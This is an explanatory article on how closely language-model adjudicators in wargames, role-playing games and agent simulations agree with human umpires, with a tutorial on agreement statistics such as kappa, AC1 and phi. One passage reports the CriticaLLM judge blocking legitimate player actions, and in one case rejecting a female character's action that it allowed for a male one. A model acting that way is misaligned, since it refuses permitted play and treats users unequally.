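# Agreement between language-model judges and human adjudicators on open-ended actions

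## How a free-text action becomes a ruling

Some games and simulations let participants attempt anything they can describe, and an adjudicator rules on what happens. The adjudicator is called an umpire in a military wargame and a game master in a tabletop role-playing game. Language models now adjudicate both kinds of game, as well as social simulations whose characters are software. A ruling on an open-ended action combines several decisions, so how closely a model's rulings match a human adjudicator's depends a good deal on which decisions one compares.

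Suppose a player writes, "I bluff my way past the guard with a forged pass." This describes an attempt but leaves the result open. The adjudicator must first check it against the current situation (is there a guard on this door, and does the character have a forged pass?) and then make up to five decisions, often without announcing each one.

| Decision | Form of the answer | A possible ruling on the forged pass |
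|---|---|---|
| May the character attempt this? | Yes or no | Yes, she stole a blank pass in an earlier scene |
| Does the attempt need a roll? | Yes or no, and if yes, on which skill | Yes, on deception |
| What are the odds? | A probability, or a number the die must reach | 60 per cent, so 9 or more on a 20-sided die |
| Does it succeed? | Success or failure | The die shows 10, a success |
| What follows? | Free text, plus changes to anything the game keeps count of | The guard lets her in and copies the pass number into his log |

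The game world changes in the last row. The character is now inside the building, and the log has a new entry. An officer who reads it an hour later may raise the alarm. The player's next action starts from this new state.

Two adjudicators can agree on one row and disagree on the next. One game master might let a confident speaker with a good forgery past a bored sentry without a roll, while another asks for a roll at 60 per cent. Two others might both set the odds at 60 per cent, see the same die and announce a success, but only one has the guard make a log entry. That entry will probably affect the rest of the game more than a few points' difference in the odds would have.

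*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) gives a worked case from an exercise in which players state the odds that their own actions will succeed and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. A player claims a 60 per cent chance, and the die shows 10. The exercise's published rules turn the claim into a target of 9 and add 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling on the same action without the rulebook's starting number, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails. Both rulings accept the action and call for a roll, and they differ only on the odds. Under the rulebook, any roll of 7 or more succeeds, a 70 per cent chance, while Gemini's ruling requires 12 or more, a 45 per cent chance. The outcomes therefore differ only when the die lands between 7 and 11. On the other fifteen faces, someone who recorded only success or failure would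 count the two adjudicators as agreeing.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, studied the second row, whether an action needs a roll, by itself. Call of Cthulhu is a horror role-playing game, and the researchers chose scenes in which the rulebook requires a roll because the action is uncertain, failure would matter and the circumstances are not routine, along with routine scenes that need no roll. A model judge answers "roll" or "automatic success", and the researchers compare its answer with a label that human game masters have checked. A model can err by granting automatic success to an action that needed a roll or by demanding a roll for something trivial. Among the cases where a model rightly asked for a roll, GPT-5.4 named the wrong skill in 3.3 per cent and GPT-5-mini in 6.1 per cent.

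Chen and colleagues left out social skills such as persuasion and fast talk, so the forged pass would not appear in their data. They excluded these skills, reasoning that human game masters' rulings vary too much with the personality of the character who hears the lie and the pacing of the story. That is sensible for a benchmark that needs a fixed answer, but it means the benchmark does not cover bluffs, threats and appeals, the actions for which a human reference (the human ruling against which one checks the model) is hardest to establish.

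### Rules, judgement and the Prussian umpires

Wargamers call the balance between rules and discretion the adjudication method, and they distinguish three kinds. In rigid adjudication, the rules determine the outcome. The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* compares this to chess. In free adjudication, the umpire decides using professional judgement, which the handbook compares to judging an art show. Semi-rigid adjudication mixes the two, usually by letting the umpire adjust or overrule the result the rules give.

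A rigid umpire faced with the forged pass would look up forged papers against an alert sentry in a table, find a 40 per cent chance of success and roll. A free umpire would consider the quality of the forgery, the hour and the guard's temper, and might announce the result without rolling. A semi-rigid umpire would raise the table's 40 per cent to 55 because the player thought to arrive at the change of shift. The *War Gamers' Handbook* says that rigid rules reduce the adjudicator's bias but may reduce flexibility, while free adjudication is simpler to run and easier to adapt during play. The college's gaming staff often use the free method because games about whole campaigns depend more on expert judgement than on tables.

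The three methods can be mixed, because an adjudicator can be free to use judgement on one decision and bound by rules on the next. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes argument-based games in which the opposing side says aloud why an action should fail. The referee then uses judgement to assign a probability of success, and a dice roll determines whether the action succeeds.

The vocabulary goes back to the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel, the first wargame a military adopted for training. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) traces how its umpires gained discretion. In Georg Leopold von Reiswitz's 1812 game, the umpire could already forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 his son added dice and tables that converted each throw into losses based on the type and number of troops, the range and the terrain. Half a century later Jacob Meckel, an officer who had fought in the war against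 France, complained that the tables made the game slow and the results artificial.

Meckel's example has three platoons attacking two entrenched ones across open ground. The tables treated the whole assault as a single calculation, so attackers who had lost a third of their men on the way arrived equal in number to the defenders and still had a good chance of winning, although real troops would have lost heart long before. Meckel's remedy, in 1873, was to have the umpire assess the state of the troops after every round of fighting and choose the odds accordingly. He moved the third decision in the table above from the rulebook to the umpire and left the fourth with the dice. Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, went much further in 1876 and dropped dice, tables and detailed rules. His model was the staff ride, an exercise in which officers moved imaginary troops over real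 ground and an umpire decided the battles as he saw fit. Schuurman notes that the umpire was still supposed to argue for his decisions in the discussion afterwards.

Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected 18 Prussian rulesets from 1824 to 1903. Sixteen use dice, one from 1903 leaves dice to the umpire's discretion, and another from the same year uses none. This is hard to reconcile with the view, common in histories of wargaming, that judgement replaced the tables. Her collection doesn't include Verdy's book, so the count describes the manuals around him and not his own practice.

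### How current systems rule

Designers of software that adjudicates with a language model face the same choice about where to use rules and where to use judgement, though they seldom describe it in those terms.

Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for simulations with language-model characters, uses an adjudicator called the "game master", a role and name taken from tabletop games. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* as a language model combined with components, small modules that each keep track of one aspect of the world. A character submits an attempt in plain English, and the game master responds with an event statement, a sentence that establishes what actually happened.

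At the start of each turn, the components update their records and the character receives whatever she can observe. She replies with an attempted action. The components register the attempt and report the state of the world, including who is where and who owns what. The language model then works through a series of intermediate questions and writes the event statement. Afterwards, the components change any quantities the event affects, and characters who would have noticed the event receive a description of it. Vezhnevets and colleagues call the tracked quantities, such as money, possessions and votes, grounded variables. An attempt that violates one of them is returned to the character as invalid. For example, if forged passes were a grounded variable, a character who had none could not bluff with one.

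Their formula for the central step is short:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

Here *a* is the attempted action at time *t*, **z** is the state of all the components, *f* is a function that turns that state into a prompt, and *p* is the language model. The event *e* is a random draw from the texts that the model might write. There is some probability that the model writes that the guard believes the lie, but no step outputs that probability unless the designer writes a component that separates the odds from the outcome. Without such a component, a researcher comparing rulings could estimate the probability only by running the same turn many times.

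In a later version of Concordia, the game master is itself built from interchangeable components. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, point out that designers can let it invent freely, hold it to hard-coded limits, or choose anything in between, which is the wargamers' scale from free to rigid. Two studies that both "use Concordia" may therefore use quite different adjudicators. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), the game master turns free-text actions into outcomes, but within scenes whose place, cast and planned events are fixed in advance. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), characters pick actions from multiple-choice lists, which removes most of the need to interpret them, and an added component decides only whether the action affects anyone else, and how.

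Snow Globe is at the free end of the scale. Hogan and Brennen (*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, 2024) built it for wargames in which players describe their moves in words. A role called control collects the plans, which players write without seeing one another's, and asks the language model to combine them into one narrative of the next month or other game period. A further instruction, "Include unexpected consequences," adds events that no player ordered, such as riots. The narrative does not show any of the five decisions separately. If the guard spots the forgery, a reader cannot tell whether the model judged the bluff impossible, unlikely to work, or reasonably likely to work but unlucky. Hogan and Brennen report that poor rulings tend to repeat text from an earlier move or invent plans that the players never stated. The second fault is an error in reading the action,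 which comes before any ruling in the strict sense. Snow Globe also lets a person take the control role, so it would be convenient for comparing human and model rulings.

*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs simplified Dungeons & Dragons adventures and makes the first decision, whether an action is valid, in a separate step. A "Judge LLM" receives the player's text, the description of the room, what the character can see and the state of the game. It answers a set of questions and classes the action as valid or invalid, giving the player a reason if it rejects the action. Only valid actions reach the game master model, which narrates what happens. In combat, a 20-sided die determines the outcome.

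Because the judge rules on validity separately, its errors there are visible. All nine experienced players who tried the system had actions rejected. In one case the judge refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical. A human game master could agree that ghosts are not physical and still allow the shot, then describe the arrow passing through. The ghost is unharmed either way, but if the shot is allowed, the player has used an arrow and a turn and learned something about ghosts. The two adjudicators therefore agree about the physics but disagree about validity, the first row of the table. Another rejection can't be explained so charitably, because the judge stopped a female character from exploring alone on the grounds that she was a girl, and accepted the same action from a male character.

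People and models can also share the work of a single ruling. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, by Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield in War Room, describes how this worked in a Pacific war exercise at the US Army War College in the 2026 academic year. Instructors loaded both teams' written plans into a language model, which looked for the points where the plans collided and recommended an outcome. When the moves led to large-scale combat, the instructors decided who had won and the model worked out the losses, such as about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades in a failed landing. The instructors then corrected the report and sometimes changed results to serve the lesson. A comparison of human and model rulings would have to specify who made which decision, because neither label accurately describes the finished ruling.

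### Grading a text and refereeing an action

Most research on model judges is about a related task, grading text written by another model. This grading has a few standard forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie. In single scoring, it gives one answer a number, say from 1 to 10. In rubric grading, it assesses how far the text meets written criteria, sometimes with the help of a reference answer.

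Pairwise comparison is the furthest from refereeing. The player at the guard post has attempted one bluff, and the adjudicator must decide whether it works. Even if there were a second wording to compare it with, preferring one over the other would not settle that.

Single scoring resembles refereeing more closely in that a referee who sets odds also produces a number, but a score measures how good the text is, while odds measure how likely the described act is to succeed in the game world. A well-written plan to stop an avalanche by talking to it should get a high score and very low odds. A model that has learned to reward good writing could confuse the two, and players have an incentive to encourage this because they want their actions to succeed.

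Rubric grading is the closest parallel to adjudicating open-ended actions. Epstein matches a fixed scoring rule to rigid adjudication, a rubric that the judge may adjust within bounds to semi-rigid adjudication, and an overall impression to free adjudication. By this mapping, the usual set-up, in which the prompt contains a rubric and the judge chooses the score, is closer to free adjudication than its users might think. But Epstein tested adjudication methods only on game actions and says that the transfer to rubric grading is an argument, not yet a result. The same caution applies to treating a judge's record on graded essays as evidence of how well it adjudicates.

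Refereeing differs from all of these forms because a grade leaves the graded text unchanged, while a ruling becomes part of the world in which everyone acts next, and often part of the material that the adjudicator consults for its next ruling. If one umpire admits the spy and another arrests her, the two games soon contain different actions, and nobody can compare the later rulings item by item. Epstein dealt with this by replaying a fixed record of actions and dice under different adjudicators, so that a changed outcome could come only from the ruling. Such a test measures single rulings and cannot show how far a whole game would diverge.

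### Agreement, reliability and validity

People who ask whether a model judge is good may be asking about any of three properties. Agreement is the extent to which two adjudicators give the same ruling on the same action. Reliability here means the extent to which one adjudicator gives the same ruling when shown the same action again. Validity is whether the ruling is right.

Reliability, agreement and correctness do not guarantee one another. A judge that rejects every bluff is perfectly reliable but useless. Two adjudicators who have both absorbed the film convention that guards never look closely at papers will agree about the forged pass, but both may be wrong about guards. The one firm connection is that poor reliability limits agreement, because an adjudicator that keeps changing its own rulings cannot consistently match any fixed set of rulings. High reliability does not ensure high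 agreement.

Validity requires a correct answer, which only parts of some rulings have. Whether a character owns a pass is a matter of record, and the Call of Cthulhu rulebook nearly settles whether climbing a wet wall under fire needs a roll, which is why Chen and colleagues could speak of errors. The odds of the bluff have no comparable answer, because the guard does not exist, the scene will never take place, and the player's sentence leaves out most of what would decide it. Hogan and Brennen make the same point about simulated crises between states, where too much depends on small, unspecified details for anyone to expect a single correct answer.

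The right ruling also depends on what the game is for. In their 2025 account of Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish between users who want a fair test of AI systems, those who want a good story, and those who want a realistic projection of events. A fair test requires the same odds for every contestant. A storyteller may let the spy through because a capture in the first scene would end the adventure. A realistic projection requires finding out how often sentries actually catch forged papers. The three kinds of user can rule differently on the same action, and each ruling can be right for its purpose.

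Realistic simulations can in principle be checked against real behavior. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) say the gold standard is to compare a model's predictions with new data on how people behave, but they concede that such data are often difficult, unethical or impossible to get. Even when the data exist, they test the simulation as a whole, so a wrong prediction could come from the characters, the game master or the scenario.

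The usual test is therefore agreement with human adjudicators. It is measurable, and it shows whether replacing the umpire with a model would change the rulings that players receive. However, its authority depends on that of the humans, which is weaker than it looks. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that wargame adjudicators are dominant players whom designers mistake for impartial controllers, and that common methods become unreliable on novel problems with little experience or data to draw on. A model that perfectly matches such an umpire reproduces one influential player's view of what would happen.

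## Agreement statistics for yes-or-no and category rulings

Several decisions in a ruling, such as whether an action is valid, needs a roll or succeeds, have only a few possible answers. When a model judge and a human adjudicator each make one of these decisions for the same set of actions, a researcher can count how often each pair of answers occurs and put the counts in a table. All the usual agreement statistics come from that table, but they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

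Most of this section uses one invented example, in which a human and a model each rule 200 actions a success or a failure.

| | Model: success | Model: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: success** | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| **Human: failure** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Observed agreement is the share of actions on which the two rulings match, here (150 + 20) / 200 = 0.85. Despite this, the model stopped only 20 of the 40 actions that the human stopped, so half the plans that would have failed under the human umpire work under the model. A judge that passed every action without reading it would still match the human on 160 of 200, for an agreement of 0.80.

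The teaching text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* makes the same point with made-up observers who answer yes or no to 100 items. Observer A answers yes to 20 items. Observer B answers yes to half of those 20, and observer C answers no to everything. B and C each agree with A on 80 items.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the standard correction in 1960. It compares observed agreement with the agreement to expect if the two adjudicators kept their habits but ruled independently of each other. Call the share of actions that an adjudicator passes their base rate. Here the human's is 0.80 and the model's 0.85. Independent rulings at those rates would both be successes 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 per cent of the time and both failures 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 per cent of the time, which makes an expected agreement of 0.71. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement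 that the pair actually covers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.48$$

Here *p*ₒ is observed agreement and *p*ₑ is expected agreement. Independent rulings would match on about 142 actions. The actual rulings match on 170, which is 28 more out of a possible 58 more.

The same observed agreement can go with a much higher kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people checked a model judge's yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response broke a given rule. Agreement was 86.7 per cent and kappa 0.71. Expected agreement was therefore about 0.54, so the verdicts must have split far more evenly than the 200 rulings do. Kappa is often far below raw agreement. Across the 21 model judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), exact agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on one benchmark.

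Kappa's baseline of independent rulings is questionable when dice are involved. Suppose two adjudicators see the same rolls and ignore what the player wrote. One always sets the target at 7 or more and the other at 12 or more, the two targets in Epstein's worked case. Their observed agreement is 0.75. Their base rates are 0.70 and 0.45, so expected agreement is 0.48 and kappa is about 0.52, all of it produced by the shared die. This is a good reason to compute kappa on decisions made before the roll and to compare odds directly where they are available.

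### What counts as chance

Most chance-corrected coefficients have the same form as kappa and differ only in *p*ₑ. Zwick (1986), in *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement*, pointed out that "chance agreement" means something different in each. It is calculated from a model of how adjudicators would rule if nothing connected their rulings, not observed in the data.

With *q* categories, let *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ be the shares of actions that the human and the model place in category *k*, and *m*ₖ the average of the two. The main choices are then:

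$$p_e^{\text{Cohen}} = \sum_k a_k b_k \qquad p_e^{\text{Fleiss}} = \sum_k m_k^2 \qquad p_e^{\text{AC1}} = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k m_k(1-m_k)$$

Cohen's version allows the two adjudicators to have different base rates. The version with squares comes from Scott's pi, an older coefficient for two raters, and it assumes that both share one base rate, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains. Fleiss' kappa extends it to any number of raters. Observed agreement then becomes the share of agreeing pairs. If three game masters rule on an action and two pass it, one of the three possible pairs agrees and the action contributes one third. For *N* actions and *R* adjudicators, with *r*ᵢₖ of them placing action *i* in category *k*,

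$$p_o = \frac{1}{N R (R-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{k} r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)$$

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha can handle missing rulings and weight some disagreements more heavily than others. With complete yes-or-no data, it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the exact relation in this case as alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa)/*NR*. For the 200 actions, the difference is about 0.001, so reporting both adds nothing.

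| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Value for the 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.710 | 0.483 |
| Fleiss' kappa (here the same as Scott's pi) | 0.711 | 0.481 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.711 | 0.482 |
| Fixed baseline of one half | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.289 | 0.789 |

The statistic with a fixed baseline, called the G-index or PABAK, sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of how often the adjudicators rule yes or no. AC1 has the lowest baseline and therefore the highest value.

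Fleiss' kappa and alpha suit a panel of human adjudicators, whose members are more or less interchangeable, but they work less well for testing a model against the panel. Three game masters and one model form six pairs, and three of those pairs don't include the model, so a single coefficient for all four could seem acceptable even if the model disagreed with all three game masters.

### When one ruling dominates

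When one ruling dominates, agreement can be very high and kappa very low. In the table, the model passes half of the actions that the human would stop, and it stops one in sixteen of those the human would pass. If the model had the same error rates on 200 easier actions, of which the human stops only 10, observed agreement would rise to 0.92 on average and kappa would fall to 0.33. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990, and it is now known as the kappa paradox.

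Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a starker case. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, one rater alone finds it in five, and the other alone finds it in two. They agree on 94.4 per cent of people, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. When only one rater gives every item the same label, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is zero. This happened in parts of the annotation for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI. When both raters give every item the same label, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports plain agreement and AC1 for one group of research papers where this occurred.

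Gwet argues that Cohen's kappa miscalculates chance agreement because it treats every ruling as a possible guess. In his account, people guess on only some items, and they agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Two game masters who both rule that a healthy adult can climb a stepladder, for example, haven't agreed by luck.

AC1 follows from a simple model of guessing. An adjudicator who knows the answer gives the correct one, and an adjudicator who doesn't know tosses a fair coin. When at least one of the two adjudicators guesses, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that someone guessed. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it by how evenly the rulings spread over the two categories, relative to a fifty-fifty split. For an average base rate *m*, this is 4*m*(1−*m*), which makes chance agreement 2*m*(1−*m*). For the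 200 actions, *m* is 0.825, so the estimated share of actions with guessing is 58 per cent and chance agreement is 0.289.

He tested this by simulating ratings of a trait present in 95 per cent of cases. When each rater guessed one time in twenty, kappa was 32 to 39 per cent below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1 per cent of it. Kappa was also much less stable, because with so few negative cases one or two rulings can change it a lot. In samples of 100, its standard deviation was about 0.16, against 0.03 for AC1.

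Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's baseline for chance agreement. If two adjudicators with the same base rate *m* rule independently, 2*m*(1−*m*) is the probability that they *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As rulings become more lopsided, agreement by chance becomes more likely, and the same level of observed agreement should count for less. Kappa falls accordingly, but AC1 rises. In their example, two raters each say yes 90 per cent of the time and never say no to the same case. They agree on 80 per cent of cases, the lowest possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

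They also question the simulation. Gwet defined "true" reliability using the same guessing model he had used to derive AC1, so AC1 would be expected to come closest to it.

The objection is serious for refereeing. The judge that passes all 200 actions unread has a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.76, barely below the 0.79 of the original judge, which stops half of the actions the human stopped. The next table compares the original judge with two others that have the same observed agreement. The lenient judge stops only ten actions, all of which the human also stopped. The third judge ruled on a different set of actions, half of which the human stopped.

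| | Original | Lenient | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both success | 150 | 160 | 85 |
| Only human success | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Only model success | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Both failure | 20 | 10 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Human's failures that the model also stopped | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 85 of 100 |

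AC1 ranks the lenient judge above the original and the judge that catches 85 per cent of failures last. Kappa gives the opposite order. The fair-coin assumption also looks doubtful for model judges, because an unsure judge could well have a default, such as letting the player succeed. Two adjudicators who share a default will agree far more often than two who toss a fair coin.

None of this fixes a kappa computed from only a few failures. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with a 2002 remark by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to achieve by any measure when the cases are all much alike. On their view, a low kappa accurately reflects a sample that gives the adjudicators few chances to show they can tell a bad plan from a good one. The remedy is to collect more actions that a human would stop. Kappa then describes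 the new sample and isn't comparable with a kappa from a sample with a different mix of good and bad actions.

The dispute is still open. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, treat the competing baselines as suited to different questions and warn against choosing one after seeing which gives the most favourable result. For a decision about replacing a human umpire, though, what matters is whether the model stops what the human would stop, which kappa measures imperfectly and AC1 mostly doesn't measure.

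### Phi, and four other names for it

Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of rulings, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. If the four cells of the table are *a* (both success), *b* (only the human), *c* (only the model) and *d* (both failure), then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{150 \times 20 - 10 \times 20}{\sqrt{160 \times 40 \times 170 \times 30}} \approx 0.49$$

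Papers on model judges often report the same correlation under different names. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on yes-or-no data Pearson's *r*, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are equal, as long as each adjudicator uses both answers at least once. The formulas for Pearson, phi and Matthews are identical. Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* applied to ranks. With only two values, every yes shares one rank and every no another, so ranking just replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order, which doesn't change the correlation.

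Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of actions. A pair counts towards agreement when both adjudicators rank the same action higher, which requires one action from the "both success" cell and one from the "both failure" cell. There are 150 × 20 = 3,000 such pairs. A pair counts against agreement when the adjudicators rank the two actions in opposite order, and there are 10 × 20 = 200 of those. The difference, 2,800, is the numerator of phi, and the correction for ties gives phi's denominator, so tau-b equals phi.

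These coefficients are equal for yes-or-no rulings, so a paper that lists three of them, all at 0.49, has presented only one piece of evidence. It is unclear how common this mistake is. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judges, and the papers that list several correlations mostly do so for graded scores, where the coefficients do differ.

Cohen's kappa is the one that adds something. It has the same numerator as phi, up to a factor of two, and a different denominator, with the result that

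$$\frac{\kappa}{\phi} = \frac{2\sqrt{AB}}{A+B}, \qquad A = (a+b)(b+d), \quad B = (a+c)(c+d)$$

The ratio is 1 when the two base rates are equal and smaller otherwise, so the gap between kappa and phi reflects how far the model's leniency differs from the human's. For the original judge, with base rates of 0.80 and 0.85, the gap is less than 0.01. The lenient judge passes 95 per cent of actions and has a phi of 0.46 but a kappa of 0.35. Such a judge may identify the worst plans fairly well but set the threshold for failure too high. Changing the threshold might fix that, whereas a judge with a low phi can't tell the plans apart.

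The gap doesn't show whether the model is stricter or more lenient than the human, but the counts do. Swapping the 10 and the 20 in the original table makes the model the stricter of the two, yet observed agreement, kappa, phi and AC1 all stay the same.

### Ties, unusable answers and refusals to rule

So far every ruling has been a success or a failure. Real adjudicators also say "partly", ask for more information or decline to answer, and the software sometimes can't extract a ruling from a model's output. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the papers they surveyed handle these cases in various ways and almost never present their approach as a deliberate choice.

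They distinguish three ways to treat a "cannot assess" verdict: leaving out every item on which either side abstained, counting an abstention as a negative verdict, or keeping it as a third category. To see how much this choice can matter, suppose the model in the 200-action table returns "cannot assess" for the 20 actions it had wrongly passed, and its other rulings stay the same.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Actions counted | Observed agreement | Kappa |
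|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 180 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Count them as failures | 200 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Keep them as a third answer | 200 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Each row measures something different. Leaving the refusals out estimates how well the model matches the human on actions where both gave a ruling. That estimate applies to all 200 actions only if the refusals are unrelated to how the missing rulings would have gone, and here the two are closely related. Counting refusals as failures is right for a game in which an action without a ruling has no effect. In a game where a refusal goes to a human umpire, the same count would attribute to the model 20 decisions it never made. The third row treats a refusal as a separate kind of ruling, which a human could have matched by also refusing.

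This example is deliberately extreme. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example, both sides abstain on 20 of 100 items and the errors fall more evenly, and the three kappas are 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37. The spread depends on which items the judge avoids, and a reader can't tell that from the coefficient. A kappa of 0.7 from a judge that abstains on 40 per cent of items isn't comparable with 0.7 from one that abstains on 5 per cent. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage, the share of items on which the judge gave a verdict, next to the agreement on those items.

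Researchers should count unusable output separately from refusals, because it is a fault in the judge. A researcher who reruns the prompt until a usable answer appears has tested a different judge from one that gets a single attempt. An "invalid action" ruling, like those the *CriticaLLM* judge gives, belongs in neither group because it is a valid ruling of "no".

Ties raise similar problems. In pairwise grading, dropping the tied pairs leaves the clearer cases. In a game, the counterpart of a tie is partial success, as when the guard lets the spy in but remembers her face. If a researcher counts partial success as success, two adjudicators who disagree only about the guard's memory count as agreeing. If the researcher counts it as failure, they count as opposed. Keeping three categories avoids both distortions, but unweighted kappa then treats a disagreement between success and partial success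 as being as serious as one between success and failure. A researcher who wants the first to count as milder has to state the weights. With three values, the five correlations also no longer give the same result.

### Pooled and separate coefficients

A comparison usually covers several decisions or several kinds of action. Pooling them into one table can produce a high kappa even when the judge does no better than chance on any of them.

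Suppose a human and a model each rule on 100 routine actions and 100 desperate ones, and their rulings are independent within each group. Each passes 90 of the routine actions, so they both pass 81, both fail one, and disagree on 18. Each passes only ten of the desperate actions, so they both pass one, both fail 81, and again disagree on 18. Kappa is 0 within each group. In the combined table, they both pass 82 actions, both fail 82, and disagree on 36, which gives an observed agreement of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.64. The model's rulings have some value because they reflect that desperate plans usually fail, but they don't help anyone decide which desperate plans should succeed.

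Rao and Callison-Burch use a rubric of two criteria to show that a pooled kappa can hide poor agreement on one of them. The easy criterion applies to 80 per cent of items and has a kappa of 0.9, while the hard one applies to 5 per cent and has a kappa of 0.2. The plain average of the two is 0.55. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, although their figures work out at about 0.89 if the judge and the human share the same base rates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) similarly reports an overall kappa of 0.74 between a panel of model judges and the human consensus, but values from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria.

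A study can also measure how often complete rulings match. If two adjudicators agree on each of five decisions 95 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they give the same complete ruling only 77 per cent of the time. This figure is useful because players experience the complete ruling, but it doesn't show which decisions the adjudicators disagree on.

Suppose two raters each tick every consequence that applies from a list such as alarm raised, character wounded and ammunition spent. An agreement statistic can either count or ignore the boxes that both leave empty. If it counts them, adding irrelevant boxes raises agreement. Menzner and Leidner, who study data in which an item can carry several labels, illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may dispute which one it shows, but all agree that it contains no other animal, so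 a longer list of animals makes them look more reliable. Empty boxes do matter in some tasks, such as when an engineer inspects an aircraft and should leave most of the possible defects unticked.

They also show that a single coefficient for the whole list is a weighted average of the coefficients for each label, with weights that depend on the baseline and are not visible in the overall figure. With a Fleiss-type baseline, a label that applies to a share *p* of rulings has weight 2*p*(1−*p*), so a label that applies to half of rulings gets 0.5 and one that applies to 5 per cent gets about 0.1. AC1 does the reverse, giving about 0.9 to the rare label and 0.5 to the common one.

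### The Landis-Koch labels

Many papers describe kappa values in words. The usual scale calls values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. The biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed these labels in a 1977 paper on statistical methods, as benchmarks for discussing its example of two neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions arbitrary. The labels are not based on any study of how much agreement is enough for a particular purpose.

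Kappa depends on the mix of cases, so the labels do too. The model described above is rated "moderate" on the original 200 actions and "fair" on the easier set, even though its habits are the same on both. The labels also don't carry over to other coefficients. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of raters on the same data, and calls them "moderate" and "substantial". Vach and Gerke consider this use of the scale illegitimate, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate. The labels are sometimes misapplied even to kappa. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for drafting appeal judgments, describes a kappa of 0.452 between a model judge and legal experts as substantial, though the scale labels it "moderate", one step lower.

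A better threshold would be based on the consequences of wrong rulings. An umpire that wrongly passes one bad plan in ten may be tolerable in a training game, but it defeats the purpose of a game meant to expose flaws in a real plan. A kappa of 0.6 does not distinguish between these situations.

### What to report for a category ruling

A report should give the table of counts before any coefficient, since readers can compute every coefficient from it. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting observed agreement and kappa alongside the table, and at least precision and recall when the full counts are missing. For refereeing, the most useful of these statistics is the share of actions the human ruled failures that the model also ruled failures, along with the same share for successes. If the report covers several decisions or kinds of action, each needs its own table. If the human or the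 model gave the same ruling every time on a decision, the report should give the counts for that decision without a coefficient.

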